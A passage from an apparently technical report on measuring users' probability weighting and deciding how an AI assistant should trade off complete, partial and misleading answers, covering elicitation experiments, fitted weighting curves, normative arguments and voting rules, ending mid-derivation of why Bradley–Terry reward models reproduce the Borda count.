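The developer then replaces the 0 with 8 and repeats the question. If the user answers 17, the left side of the equation is the same as before, so u(17) − u(8) must equal u(8) − u(0). Further answers of 27 and 38 minutes would complete a scale of equal steps, with utilities of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The method works however the user weights a 50% chance, as long as they weight it consistently. Wakker and Deneffe point out that it works even when nobody knows the probability, for example when the outcome depends on whether an operation succeeds.

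After measuring the utilities, the developer can measure w. The two-step method in Abdellaoui (2000), *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, assumes no particular shape for the utility function or w. In the second step, the user compares 17 minutes for certain with a chance p of 38 minutes, otherwise nothing. At the p where the user finds the two equally good, w(p) equals the utility of 17 minutes, which is 1/2. Repeating the comparison with other amounts of time whose utilities are known, in place of the 17 minutes, gives more points on the curve of w.

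Wakker and Deneffe tested their method against the older ones on 54 students and medical residents in Copenhagen and Leiden. They imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. The trade-off questions produced a scale of equal steps in utility from 6 years to about 31. If people maximised expected utility, the probability equivalents of the three points in between would be 25%, 50% and 75%. The 20 people who answered those questions gave averages of 54%, 70% and 88%, which suggested more caution than the trade-off method did. Certainty equivalents also suggested more caution, but by much less. When the outcomes were money, the probability equivalents were 36%, 56% and 79%, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the trade-off results.

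Utility curved similarly for money and years of life, so Wakker and Deneffe attribute the greater caution about years of life to larger departures from expected utility. A w that the developer measures with minutes or money may therefore be wrong for questions about medicine.

The wording of the questions matters too. Applying Abdellaoui's second step to the averages for years of life gives a w(0.54) of roughly 0.25, a w(0.70) of 0.50 and a w(0.88) of 0.75. This is close to the curve of the cautious users in the running example, which gives 0.29, 0.49 and 0.77 for the same chances. But Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, also used years of life and found an inverse S. They interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona and had them adjust only years, not probabilities, because people pay more attention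 to whatever quantity they are adjusting.

In one question, the student had a 10% chance of moving up one step on the utility scale and a 90% chance of losing some years. If the largest loss the student accepts is a third of a step, then w(0.10) × 1 = (1 − w(0.10)) × 1/3, so w(0.10) is 1/4. The median in the experiment was 0.253. For chances of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the medians were 0.357, 0.526, 0.668 and 0.707. The two experiments had different participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the question format, but a developer should be wary of labelling users cautious based on one format.

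The trade-off method is also demanding. Each answer feeds into the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Wakker and Deneffe dropped 13 of their 54 participants, mostly for contradictory or incomplete answers. Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated random mistakes of about 5% and found that these mistakes changed the group's average weights by less than 5%, but this is only weak evidence that one person's curve is precise.

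### Fitting utilities and weights together

Developers who can't interview every user can choose a formula for each function and estimate all the parameters at once from ordinary answers. The two most common formulas for w are Tversky and Kahneman's,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the two-parameter version of Prelec's,

w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α).

Tversky and Kahneman's formula reduces to w(p) = p when γ = 1, and the two-parameter formula does so when α and β are both 1. Lowering γ or α bends the curve into a stronger inverse S. Raising β lowers the whole curve, which makes the person more pessimistic. Tversky and Kahneman's single parameter sets both curvature and pessimism, so their formula cannot represent someone who is cautious at every probability.

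In maximum-likelihood fitting, the developer chooses the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. If users state certainty equivalents, each parameter setting predicts a certainty equivalent for each lottery, and the real answers scatter around these predictions. L'Haridon and Vieider assume that this scatter follows a normal distribution whose width grows with the gap between the lottery's two prizes. If users choose between lotteries, the developer can use the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, replacing the rewards with the lotteries' rank-dependent values.

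Fitting uses noisy data efficiently, but the conclusions depend on the formulas. L'Haridon and Vieider's main analysis treats utility as proportional to money within gains and within losses, so any curvature in people's real utilities ends up in the estimates of w. They consider this reasonable because their prizes were small, at most about €30. In a separate analysis with curved utility, the differences between countries were still mostly in the weights.

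Bleichrodt and Pinto collected the estimates from earlier experiments with money. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman's γ was 0.61, and Prelec's α was 0.74 in a study by Wu and Gonzalez, with β fixed at 1. In 1999, Gonzalez and Wu estimated utilities and weights together, using another formula, w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), and got δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44. L'Haridon and Vieider's worldwide estimates for Prelec's formula are α = 0.602 and β = 0.908. The table applies these four curves to the running example, with its original utilities.

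| Curve | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | 0.444 | 0.430 | 0.447 | C, A, B |
| Gonzalez–Wu, δ = 0.77, γ = 0.44 | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.451 | C, A, B |
| Prelec, α = 0.74, β = 1 | 0.487 | 0.481 | 0.484 | A, C, B |
| Prelec, α = 0.602, β = 0.908 | 0.502 | 0.494 | 0.503 | C, A, B |

All four rank B last, although expected utility ranks it first. They don't settle the order of A and C. On the worldwide curve, C leads by only 0.0002, and raising β from 0.908 to about 0.92 would put A ahead.

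### How much people differ

Averages like these aren't enough, because people weight probabilities differently. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) looked for distinct types of people in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment with real gains and losses. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes a population made up of a few types and estimates each type's parameters and each person's probability of belonging to it. In all three experiments, about 80% of participants departed significantly from linear weighting, as prospect theory describes. The other 20% weighted probabilities almost linearly and behaved much like people who maximise expected value. The model assigned nearly everyone to one type with a probability close to 1.

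Bleichrodt and Pinto classified each student's curve. Over 80% were steep at both ends. Depending on how the researchers estimated utilities between the points on the scale, 7% to 11% were concave, like those of hopeful users, and 4% to 9% were convex, like those of cautious users. None were linear, but the test for linearity required at least three changes in slope to be exactly zero, so an expected-utility maximiser who made small mistakes would fail it. The 20% that Bruhin and colleagues found is a better guide to how many people come close to maximising expected utility.

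L'Haridon and Vieider compared 2,939 students in 30 countries, who each stated certainty equivalents for up to 28 lotteries and were paid for one of their choices. Every country's average curve was an inverse S. Most values of α were between 0.5 and 0.9, with Nigeria lower. Pessimism varied more systematically. Germany, Australia and the United States had the highest β for gains, and Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria had the lowest. Their regression implies that β is about 0.15 lower in a country with a tenth of US income per person. In the running example, the order of A and C changes at a β of about 0.92. National averages lie on both sides of this value, so users in different countries could plausibly disagree about those two configurations even with identical utilities.

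The participants were all students, so the differences between countries may not be the same in the general population. Within countries, characteristics such as gender, height and subject of study were related to w, but they explained little of the variation between individuals. A demographic profile is therefore a poor guide to a user's attitude to risk, and a developer has to ask the user or observe their choices.

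### Learning from simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested whether a learning method can recover rewards and risk attitudes together. In their simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, each result has five features: distance from the nearest pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, path smoothness and number of collisions. The simulated users' true reward is a weighted sum of these, with the largest positive weight on progress (0.30) and the largest negative weight on collisions (−0.25).

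Some simulated users maximise expected reward. Others follow full prospect theory, with a reference point, extra weight on losses and an inverse-S probability weighting function w. One prospect-theory profile uses Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, including a multiplier of 2.25 on losses. Another, called "Strong", raises the multiplier to 3 and bends w further. The users compare pairs of robot actions and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they sometimes make mistakes.

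Tung and colleagues trained two learners on these comparisons. The expected-utility learner estimates only the five feature weights, while the prospect-theory learner also estimates the parameters for losses, curvature and weighting. They gave each learner new scenes and measured its regret, which is the value the user would have got from their own best action minus the value they get from the learner's choice. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Each learner did better only when its model matched the users', so the prospect-theory learner had the lower regret with both prospect-theory profiles.

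This confirms that misattribution can lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the regret comes from probability weighting. The prospect-theory users differ from the others in three ways, and a multiplier of 2.25 on losses could produce much of the regret by itself. The profile based on Tversky and Kahneman also doesn't quite match their model, because Tung and colleagues put the estimate of 0.61 into Prelec's formula. This gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.78, while Tversky and Kahneman's own formula gives 0.71.

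The matching learner also had the advantage of using the same equations that generated the data. No developer will have this advantage with real users, because people follow neither model exactly.

### One distortion for everybody

Other researchers have built prospect theory into the training of language models without measuring anyone's risk attitude. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this first with KTO, a method they published in 2024. KTO learns from answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need people to compare pairs of answers. Its training objective is based on prospect theory's value function, with a reference point and different treatment of gains and losses, but leaves out probability weighting.

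Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add probability weighting in *Humanline*. They argue that training should reflect the chances people perceive, and that people overestimate the chance of extreme outputs and underestimate the chance of typical ones. They couldn't measure these perceptions over the huge number of possible outputs, so they assumed the weighting curve has the same shape as in experiments with money.

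In practice, they change existing training methods in two ways. Every few steps, they update the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that training uses for comparison. They also set limits on how much more or less likely the new model can make a piece of text than the reference model does. Beyond those limits, the piece stops affecting training. They prove that a similar limit in two widely used methods, PPO and GRPO, is a special case of sampling according to distorted probabilities.

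The Humanline changes can make training cheaper. Methods that keep drawing fresh answers from the model usually outperform methods that reuse a fixed set. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, training on fresh answers gave a win rate against a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed set did. With the Humanline changes, a fixed set of good answers worked as well as fresh ones.

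These results don't show that the assumed curve describes users, because the limits might help by making training more stable, which was their original purpose. Humanline also defines an "outcome" as the change in how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, so the distortion doesn't apply to the risks in the running example, which concern what happens to a user who receives the text. And since Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh use one typical curve for the whole population, a developer could not learn from it that cautious users want A and inverse-S users want C.

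### Sample size, noise and pooling

Users would have to compare the configurations directly many times before the noise in their choices averaged out. Suppose a cautious user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by 10. This user would choose a sure partly useful answer over no answer 97% of the time. But A is worth only 0.014 more than B to them, so they would choose A just 53.6% of the time. The developer would need nearly 800 independent comparisons before the expected lead over 50% was twice its standard error.

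Questions on which the two types disagree strongly are much more informative. If users choose between getting no answer for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of a complete answer and a 60% chance of a misleading one, the same formula predicts that cautious users will reject the gamble 85% of the time and inverse-S users 24% of the time. A few questions like this can distinguish the two types if the developer already knows the users' utilities. The developer can then calculate the ranking of A, B and C instead of observing it.

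Pooling answers from many users reduces noise, but the pooled result can fail to describe any of them. The average of the cautious curve, p², and the hopeful curve, 2p − p², is exactly p. If the developer averages the valuations of equal numbers of cautious and hopeful users, the result is therefore indistinguishable from expected utility and ranks the configurations B, A, C, which is neither group's ranking. A mixture model like that of Bruhin and colleagues avoids this problem by estimating each type separately. It also lets a developer use earlier users' answers to classify a new user from fewer questions.

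Precise estimates of a user's utilities and probability weighting are useless if they don't predict what the user does. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed the evidence for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. One way to estimate them is a price list, a series of choices in which the risky option gradually becomes more attractive. A list for a travel assistant might include a choice between two journeys. The first has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, while the second has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who prefers the first dislikes the wider spread, but we can't tell from this choice whether the dislike comes from utility or from weighting.

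Such hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones. In an experiment by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people avoided risk more when the money was real, and they became more cautious as real stakes rose, but not as hypothetical stakes rose. Different methods of asking about hypothetical choices also tend to give inconsistent results for the same people, so Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend coarser models when the data are noisy.

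In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, people's answers to how willing they were to take risks in general predicted their choices in experiments with real payoffs, as did their reports of concrete behaviour such as smoking or traffic offences. A developer could ask every new user one such question, then refine the estimate by asking after a real decision whether the user was happy with the risk. But the answer is a single number, and the types in the running example differ in which parts of the probability scale they are sensitive to. Cautious and inverse-S users both turn down many gambles and might both describe themselves as fairly careful, yet one group ranks C last and the other ranks it first.

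## Deciding whether probability weighting should count

Suppose the developer has good estimates of each user's utilities and probability weighting function w. The utilities clearly should count, since they describe how good each answer is for the user. It is harder to decide whether w should count, because it may reflect either a considered attitude to risk or a mistake about the chances. Clatterbuck and colleagues admit that the two can be difficult to tell apart.

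The developer could let the weights count, correct for them, apply one attitude to everybody, or give different users different configurations.

### Letting the weights count

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the weights in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Expected utility theory lets people decide how much they value each outcome, but not how much a bad possibility should count against an equally likely good one. Buchak argues that people may reasonably decide this too. Someone who chooses once gets one result, not the average, so they can sensibly care more about the worst that might happen, or about the best. Buchak uses the same formula as rank-dependent utility, which economists mostly use to describe behaviour, but regards w as part of how a rational person pursues their aims.

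*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) supports this with the case of an automated rescue centre that must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If all lives are equally valuable, the second accident has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives against 1. Thoma expects many people to save the one person anyway, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the chance of saving three fell to 34%, the expected number saved would still be above 1, but the case for the certain rescue would be stronger. A cautious user whose w gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25 would value the second rescue at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, and so would also save the one.

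Letting the weights count also respects users' choices. If a cautious user has seen the percentages and asks for A, a developer who supplies B because its average is higher overrules an informed decision about the user's own affairs.

The classic objection is that people who weight probabilities may not stick to their own plans. Suppose an assistant has nothing to offer on half of all requests and can guess on the other half, with a 60% chance of being right. A cautious user choosing a rule in advance values never guessing at 0.333 and guessing whenever possible at 1/3 × 0.80² + 2/3 × 0.30² = 0.273, so they tell the assistant never to guess. But once a request arrives on which it could guess, the same user values the guess at 0.60² = 0.36, more than 0.333, and wants the assistant to guess. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, for the same reason that they never make both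 Allais choices.

Defenders of risk-weighting can reply that the user's situation has changed, because half of the uncertainty is gone by the time the request arrives, and that a user who foresees the change of mind can commit to a rule. This makes the user's behaviour understandable, but the developer still has to know which decision to respect. Two users with identical attitudes will get different behaviour from the assistant if one sets a rule in a menu and the other decides request by request.

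In the running example, if the developer lets the weights count, the three types' rankings conflict, and the developer still needs a rule for combining them. Combining the valuations behind the rankings can make unanimity conflict with dominance.

### Correcting for the weights

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, keep probability weighting out of the final decision. They use prospect theory to interpret people's answers to questions about risk, and expected utility to work out what people should do.

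For cautious users in the running example, the probability equivalent of no answer was 58%. The correction applies their weighting function w to this figure, which gives the true utility, 0.58², or about 1/3. The developer then discards w and calculates expected utility. If the developer corrects each user's feedback with that user's own w, everyone ranks the configurations B, A, C.

In an experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between utilities measured with probability equivalents and those measured with certainty equivalents. This suggests that the corrected utilities measure something more stable than either method does alone. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using the corrected utilities when the analyst can't work through the biases with the person.

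The correction depends on having the right curve for each user. In a calculation made for this report, the developer corrects everybody's answers with the inverse-S curve. The utilities of no answer and a partly useful answer then come out as 0.54 and 0.72 for cautious users and as 0.28 and 0.46 for hopeful users, when the true values are 0.33 and 0.67 for both. With the estimated utilities, expected utility ranks the configurations C, A, B for both types, so B comes last instead of first. A developer who knows only the average curve could therefore do more harm than good by correcting the answers.

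The case for correcting probability weighting is that users want good answers, and a distorted sense of the chances gets in the way. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky, the founders of prospect theory, wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They offered the weights as a description of what people do, not as advice. All three types also choose B when they think about 1,000 independent uses, so a developer who gives them B for a single request could claim to be following their preference over many uses.

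### Whether the weights are mistakes

One way to test for mistakes is to look for the same pattern where there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked participants to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery version would pay the contents of one box opened at random. The riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, would pay the total of all the boxes divided by 100. That is $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake.

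Participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued sets with 10 full boxes and undervalued sets with 90, and did the reverse when the boxes held losses. This pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Counting loss aversion too, 82% of participants showed the familiar biases in mirrors, and only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. People with stronger biases in mirrors also tended to have stronger biases in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from the difficulty of valuing a lottery, and that policy should not accommodate it.

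Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in a comment on the paper and attributed its results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The others mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Presenting the reanalysis on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. The figure was about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can look like probability weighting, because somebody who picks a number at random will usually value a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50.

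In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of the mirrors still deviated from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task that tested for the biases, and about 75% of individual deviations were in that direction. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach, and error rates fell as participants worked through them.

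Both descriptions of the data are accurate. In this group, the typical mirror valuation was right, and most of the wrong ones erred in the same direction. But careless answers would lean in that direction too, so the 75% can't show that participants who understood the task made a systematic mistake.

New experiments with more than 4,000 participants come closer to settling the matter. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a sure amount of money and either a gamble or a riskless payment that they had to calculate. In one condition, they first filled in a table of the possible payments and their chances, which revealed who had mistaken a riskless payment for a gamble. The researchers balanced the amounts so that anyone who always took the higher expected payment would choose the plainly stated sure amount half the time. With real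 gambles, participants chose that sure amount 74% of the time. In the riskless tasks, they chose it 71% of the time when they had mistaken the payment for a gamble and 53% of the time when they hadn't.

Confusion does not seem to explain the caution about real gambles. Participants who passed the comprehension questions chose the sure amount slightly more often than those who made errors (77% against 71%). Bernheim and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour in riskless tasks doesn't show that risky choices are mistaken. However, they tested caution about small stakes and the effect of reducing two probabilities by the same proportion, not the whole weighting curve. Their tables also missed a substantial share of the mistakes in riskless tasks, so they probably missed some mistakes about gambles too.

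Asking users how sure they are would not identify the mistakes either. When participants were less than fully confident about a risky choice, their most common explanation, given for half of these choices, was that the option they had chosen was risky. Only 22% of these choices had main explanations suggesting that the participant might have decided badly.

Another objection to Oprea's reasoning, from Wakker, is that if complexity causes people to weight probabilities unevenly, it explains the weights and doesn't replace them. A developer who wants to predict users' choices needs w whether or not complexity is the cause. Whether to act on w depends on which choices deserve respect, and the cause of the weights is only part of the answer.

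The evidence of error also applies to some users more than others. Careless answers drift towards the middle of the scale, so they make small chances look too large and large chances too small, which produces the inverse-S shape. Carelessness can't explain why a cautious user undervalues small chances as well as large ones, or why a hopeful user overvalues both. A developer might therefore correct the probability weighting of inverse-S users only, who would then rank the configurations B, A, C. Hopeful users already put B first, so two of the three types would agree on the best configuration.

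### One attitude for everybody

Developers often have to choose for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for such a person should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Thoma finds such a principle attractive for AI systems that act for users who can't adjust the settings. The principle rests on the idea that people have a stronger complaint when they are exposed to a risk they would have refused than when they miss a gamble they would have taken.

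In the running example, cautious users, whose curve is p², have the most cautious attitude. The hopeful curve exceeds p² by 2p(1 − p) and the inverse-S curve exceeds it by 2p(1 − p)², and neither amount is ever negative. Cautious users therefore value every lottery no more than the other types do, and a developer who adopts their attitude chooses A. Hopeful users lose the most from this choice because they rank A last.

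The developer must also decide how much caution is reasonable. Suppose the most cautious acceptable curve is w(p) = pᶜ, where a higher c means more caution. By this report's own calculation, the developer should choose A for any c above about 1.35 and B for any c between 1 and 1.35, so the exact limit hardly matters for this choice. It matters much more for guessing, where the cautious users' threshold of 58% corresponds to c = 2, and the threshold rises to 69% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 10. An assistant with a 90% threshold would rarely mislead anyone, but it would also withhold many answers that most users would want.

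Real weighting curves may cross, and then nobody is the most cautious overall. In a population of expected-utility maximisers and inverse-S users, for example, the inverse-S users are more cautious about chances above one half and less cautious about chances below it. If the developer follows whichever curve is lower at each point, A is worth 0.481, C 0.473 and B 0.462, so the developer chooses A. But expected-utility maximisers prefer B and inverse-S users prefer C, so this extra caution gives everyone their second choice.

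A developer could also set one attitude for everybody by looking at all requests together. It is often unclear whether an AI system acts for the individual user or for somebody who controls many systems, such as a developer or regulator, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. In the rescue case, a person who faces the decision once may reasonably choose to save one life for certain. A designer who settles 100 independent cases at once can either save 100 people for certain or take the risky option each time, which saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that the certain option then looks unreasonably cautious, so a designer who considers the cases together should make the system neutral about risk in each one.

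The same reasoning favours B over A, but it requires far more requests because their average utilities are so close. B averages 0.0067 more utility per request, while the difference between one result from B and one from A has a standard deviation of 0.371. If results are independent, B has just over a 70% chance of producing more total utility after 1,000 requests, and it takes about 17,000 requests to reach 99%. A large developer handles that many requests quickly, but few individual users will ever make that many.

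Near-certainty about the total may not reassure the users. If a million people make one request each, B misleads about 80,000 more of them than A does, and the better answers other people receive don't help those 80,000. Judging by the total assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which the argument about repetition doesn't establish. The calculation also requires independent results. If the model repeats the same error to every user, adding more users doesn't average it away.

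Thoma also sees a problem for the common view that users and developers share responsibility for what an AI system does. A system's choice may be justifiable only as part of a large set of choices. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for such a choice if they had no control over the system's design and would have been right to choose differently in their own case.

### A different configuration for each user

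If one person's configuration doesn't affect anyone else, the developer may not need to combine the rankings. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who are choosing between a popular restaurant and a mediocre one. Both value the popular restaurant more than twice as much, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the popular restaurant, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one, which takes reservations. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would treat them identically, and at least one of them would be unhappy with the result.

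In the running example, the developer would give A to cautious users, B to hopeful users and C to inverse-S users. The table compares this with giving everybody the same configuration. The last column assumes equal numbers of each type.

| Policy | Value to cautious users | Value to hopeful users | Value to inverse-S users | Average expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the weights: B for all | 0.359 | 0.654 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
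| Cautious default: A for all | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Personalise: A, B and C | 0.373 | 0.654 | 0.517 | 0.500 |

Every user values personalisation at least as highly as either of the other policies, but its expected utility is slightly lower than that of giving everybody B. A developer who believes that the probability weights are mistakes will therefore see personalisation as helping people to act on those mistakes.

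Clatterbuck and colleagues think the right degree of personalisation depends on the user's relationship with the system. They distinguish proxy agents, which represent a user and should copy the user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer should fix or tightly limit. Human professions show a similar range. A personal assistant and a client can agree on almost any arrangement, but lawyers have to follow their profession's standards. The right degree also depends on the stakes, the effects on other people, and whether the user entered the relationship freely.

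The developer has duties even when the agent acts as a user's proxy. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent with a reckless attitude to risk can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. They discuss a duty of care towards users and duties to society concerning misuse, direct harm and damage that builds up slowly. This suggests that users should choose only among configurations the developer allows. For example, suppose a configuration gives complete answers half the time and misleading answers the other half. Hopeful users would value it at 0.75, well above the 0.654 they assign to B. A developer could offer them B but not this configuration, because people who are misled often pass the error on.

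Shared effects can rule out personalisation entirely. Thoma describes an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller about self-driving cars. If owners can choose their car's ethical settings, each may pick a selfish one, even though they would all prefer everyone to pick an altruistic one. A single compulsory setting is then better for each owner by their own standards. Thoma makes similar points about fuel-efficient driving and about cars that coordinate to prevent traffic jams. The same problem arises for the assistant when a team stores its answers in a common document. If a hopeful member uses B, cautious colleagues will read answers of which 15% are misleading, even if they get A for their own requests.

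### How stable users' preferences are

Personalisation also assumes that users have a lasting attitude that the developer can match. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this assumption for human feedback in general. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people judged how harmful a request was, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

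Removing the least consistent people from PluriHarms changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of requests. So how a developer handles unstable answers can affect the result, but this doesn't show that removing people makes the result more accurate. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so removing the others also removes a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance.

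Neither dataset measures attitudes to risk, and people whose attitudes are stable can still contradict themselves. Under the previous section's assumptions, cautious users reject the gamble described there 85% of the time and inverse-S users reject it 24% of the time. If they make this choice twice, independently, cautious users will contradict themselves about 26% of the time and inverse-S users about 36% of the time, although their w never changes.

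Repeating the question helps to separate noise from a missing preference. If a developer knows that a user is one of these two types, they can ask five times and go by the majority of the answers. Under the same assumptions, this will correctly classify 97% of cautious users and 91% of inverse-S users. If users' answers over several weeks fit these types much less well, the developer has reason to doubt that those users have a settled attitude to risk. The cautious default is then sensible for them, since their attitude is unknown.

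Better measurement doesn't remove the disagreement within a team that shares one assistant. If a cautious user, a hopeful user and an inverse-S user have all thought carefully about the risk, they still want different configurations, and the team can have only one.

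## Applying voting rules to the rankings

Staff who have to share one assistant could vote on how to configure it. Suppose 40% of a company's staff are cautious, 35% are hopeful and 25% are inverse-S users. For a single request, cautious users rank the configurations A, B, C, hopeful users rank them B, C, A, and inverse-S users rank them C, A, B. No ranking has majority support, so the result depends on the voting rule.

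### Four ways to count the same votes

Plurality counts first choices. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, passes those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, so here first place is worth 2 points and second place 1. Copeland's rule compares each pair of options by majority vote and counts how many of these votes each option wins. The results for every 100 members of staff are as follows.

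| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 40 | 35 | 25 | A |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 65 | 35 | eliminated | A |
| Borda (points) | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| Copeland (pairs won) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |

A wins under plurality because it has the most first choices, and it wins the runoff because it gains all of C's votes. B wins the Borda count because only 25 people rank it last, compared with 35 for A and 40 for C. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda generally favours options that most people find acceptable over options with strong support and strong opposition. Its critics complain that this benefits bland answers.

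Copeland's rule produces a tie because the majorities form a cycle. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The group has no consistent ranking even though each user does. Whichever configuration the company adopts, at least 60% of the staff would prefer one particular alternative.

Kemeny's rule breaks the cycle by choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences among the voters. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 of the 300 preferences, ahead of B, C, A with 170 and C, A, B with 150. A wins, and the rule overrides the smallest majority, the 60% who prefer C to A.

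### Updating by majority vote

Developers seldom put all their configurations to a single vote. They are more likely to test a new version against the current one and switch if most users prefer it. If the company starts with B, a majority supports switching to A, a majority then supports switching from A to C, and 75% support going back to B.

A series of majority votes can even leave every user worse off by their own standards. Every user ranks configuration D, the earlier variant of A that misleads less often, immediately above A. Suppose the company starts with D. A 60% majority replaces it with C, a 75% majority replaces C with B, and a 65% majority replaces B with A.

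Whoever sets the order of the votes can also influence which option wins. Somebody who wants C can put A against B first, because A wins and then loses to C. Somebody who wants B can start with A against C.

Cycles need at least three options, and they cannot occur if there are only two types of voters, since the larger type wins every vote. An option that beats every other in a majority vote is a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if a set of answers has no Condorcet winner, some of the answers must form a cycle. If there are no ties, each answer in such a set loses to another. Moving repeatedly from an answer to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an answer already visited, because the set is finite.

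### Losing options and near-copies

Removing C, which comes last in the Borda count, changes the winner from B to A. With only A and B left, A wins by 65 points to 35. B led when C was included because 75% of voters rank B above C, while only 40% rank A above C. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

Adding an option can also change the winner. If the developer replaces A with D, B still wins, with 110 points to D's 105 and C's 85. If the developer adds D without removing A, D wins easily with 205 points, to 145 each for B and C and 105 for A. Every voter ranks D above A, so keeping A gives D an extra point from each of them. A developer could therefore favor a configuration by entering a slightly worse copy of it.

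Near-copies are especially common when people compare answers from a language model, since a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so answers in a crowded region get smaller weights. Its guarantee depends on the developer's measure of closeness and assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. By this report's own calculation, if A and D share the weight of a single option, B wins again when people choose between A and D almost at random, but D still wins if everybody reliably picks D over A.

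### Why reward models reproduce the Borda count

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry reward model are in effect using the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for feedback from people whose preferences differ. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

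Their proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons between options y and z in which people choose y. Assume that the developer compares every pair equally often and can give each option any reward r. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that the model's predicted chance that y beats z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that minimise

L = −Σ P(y, z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)),

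where the sum covers every ordered pair of different options. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to L. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)),

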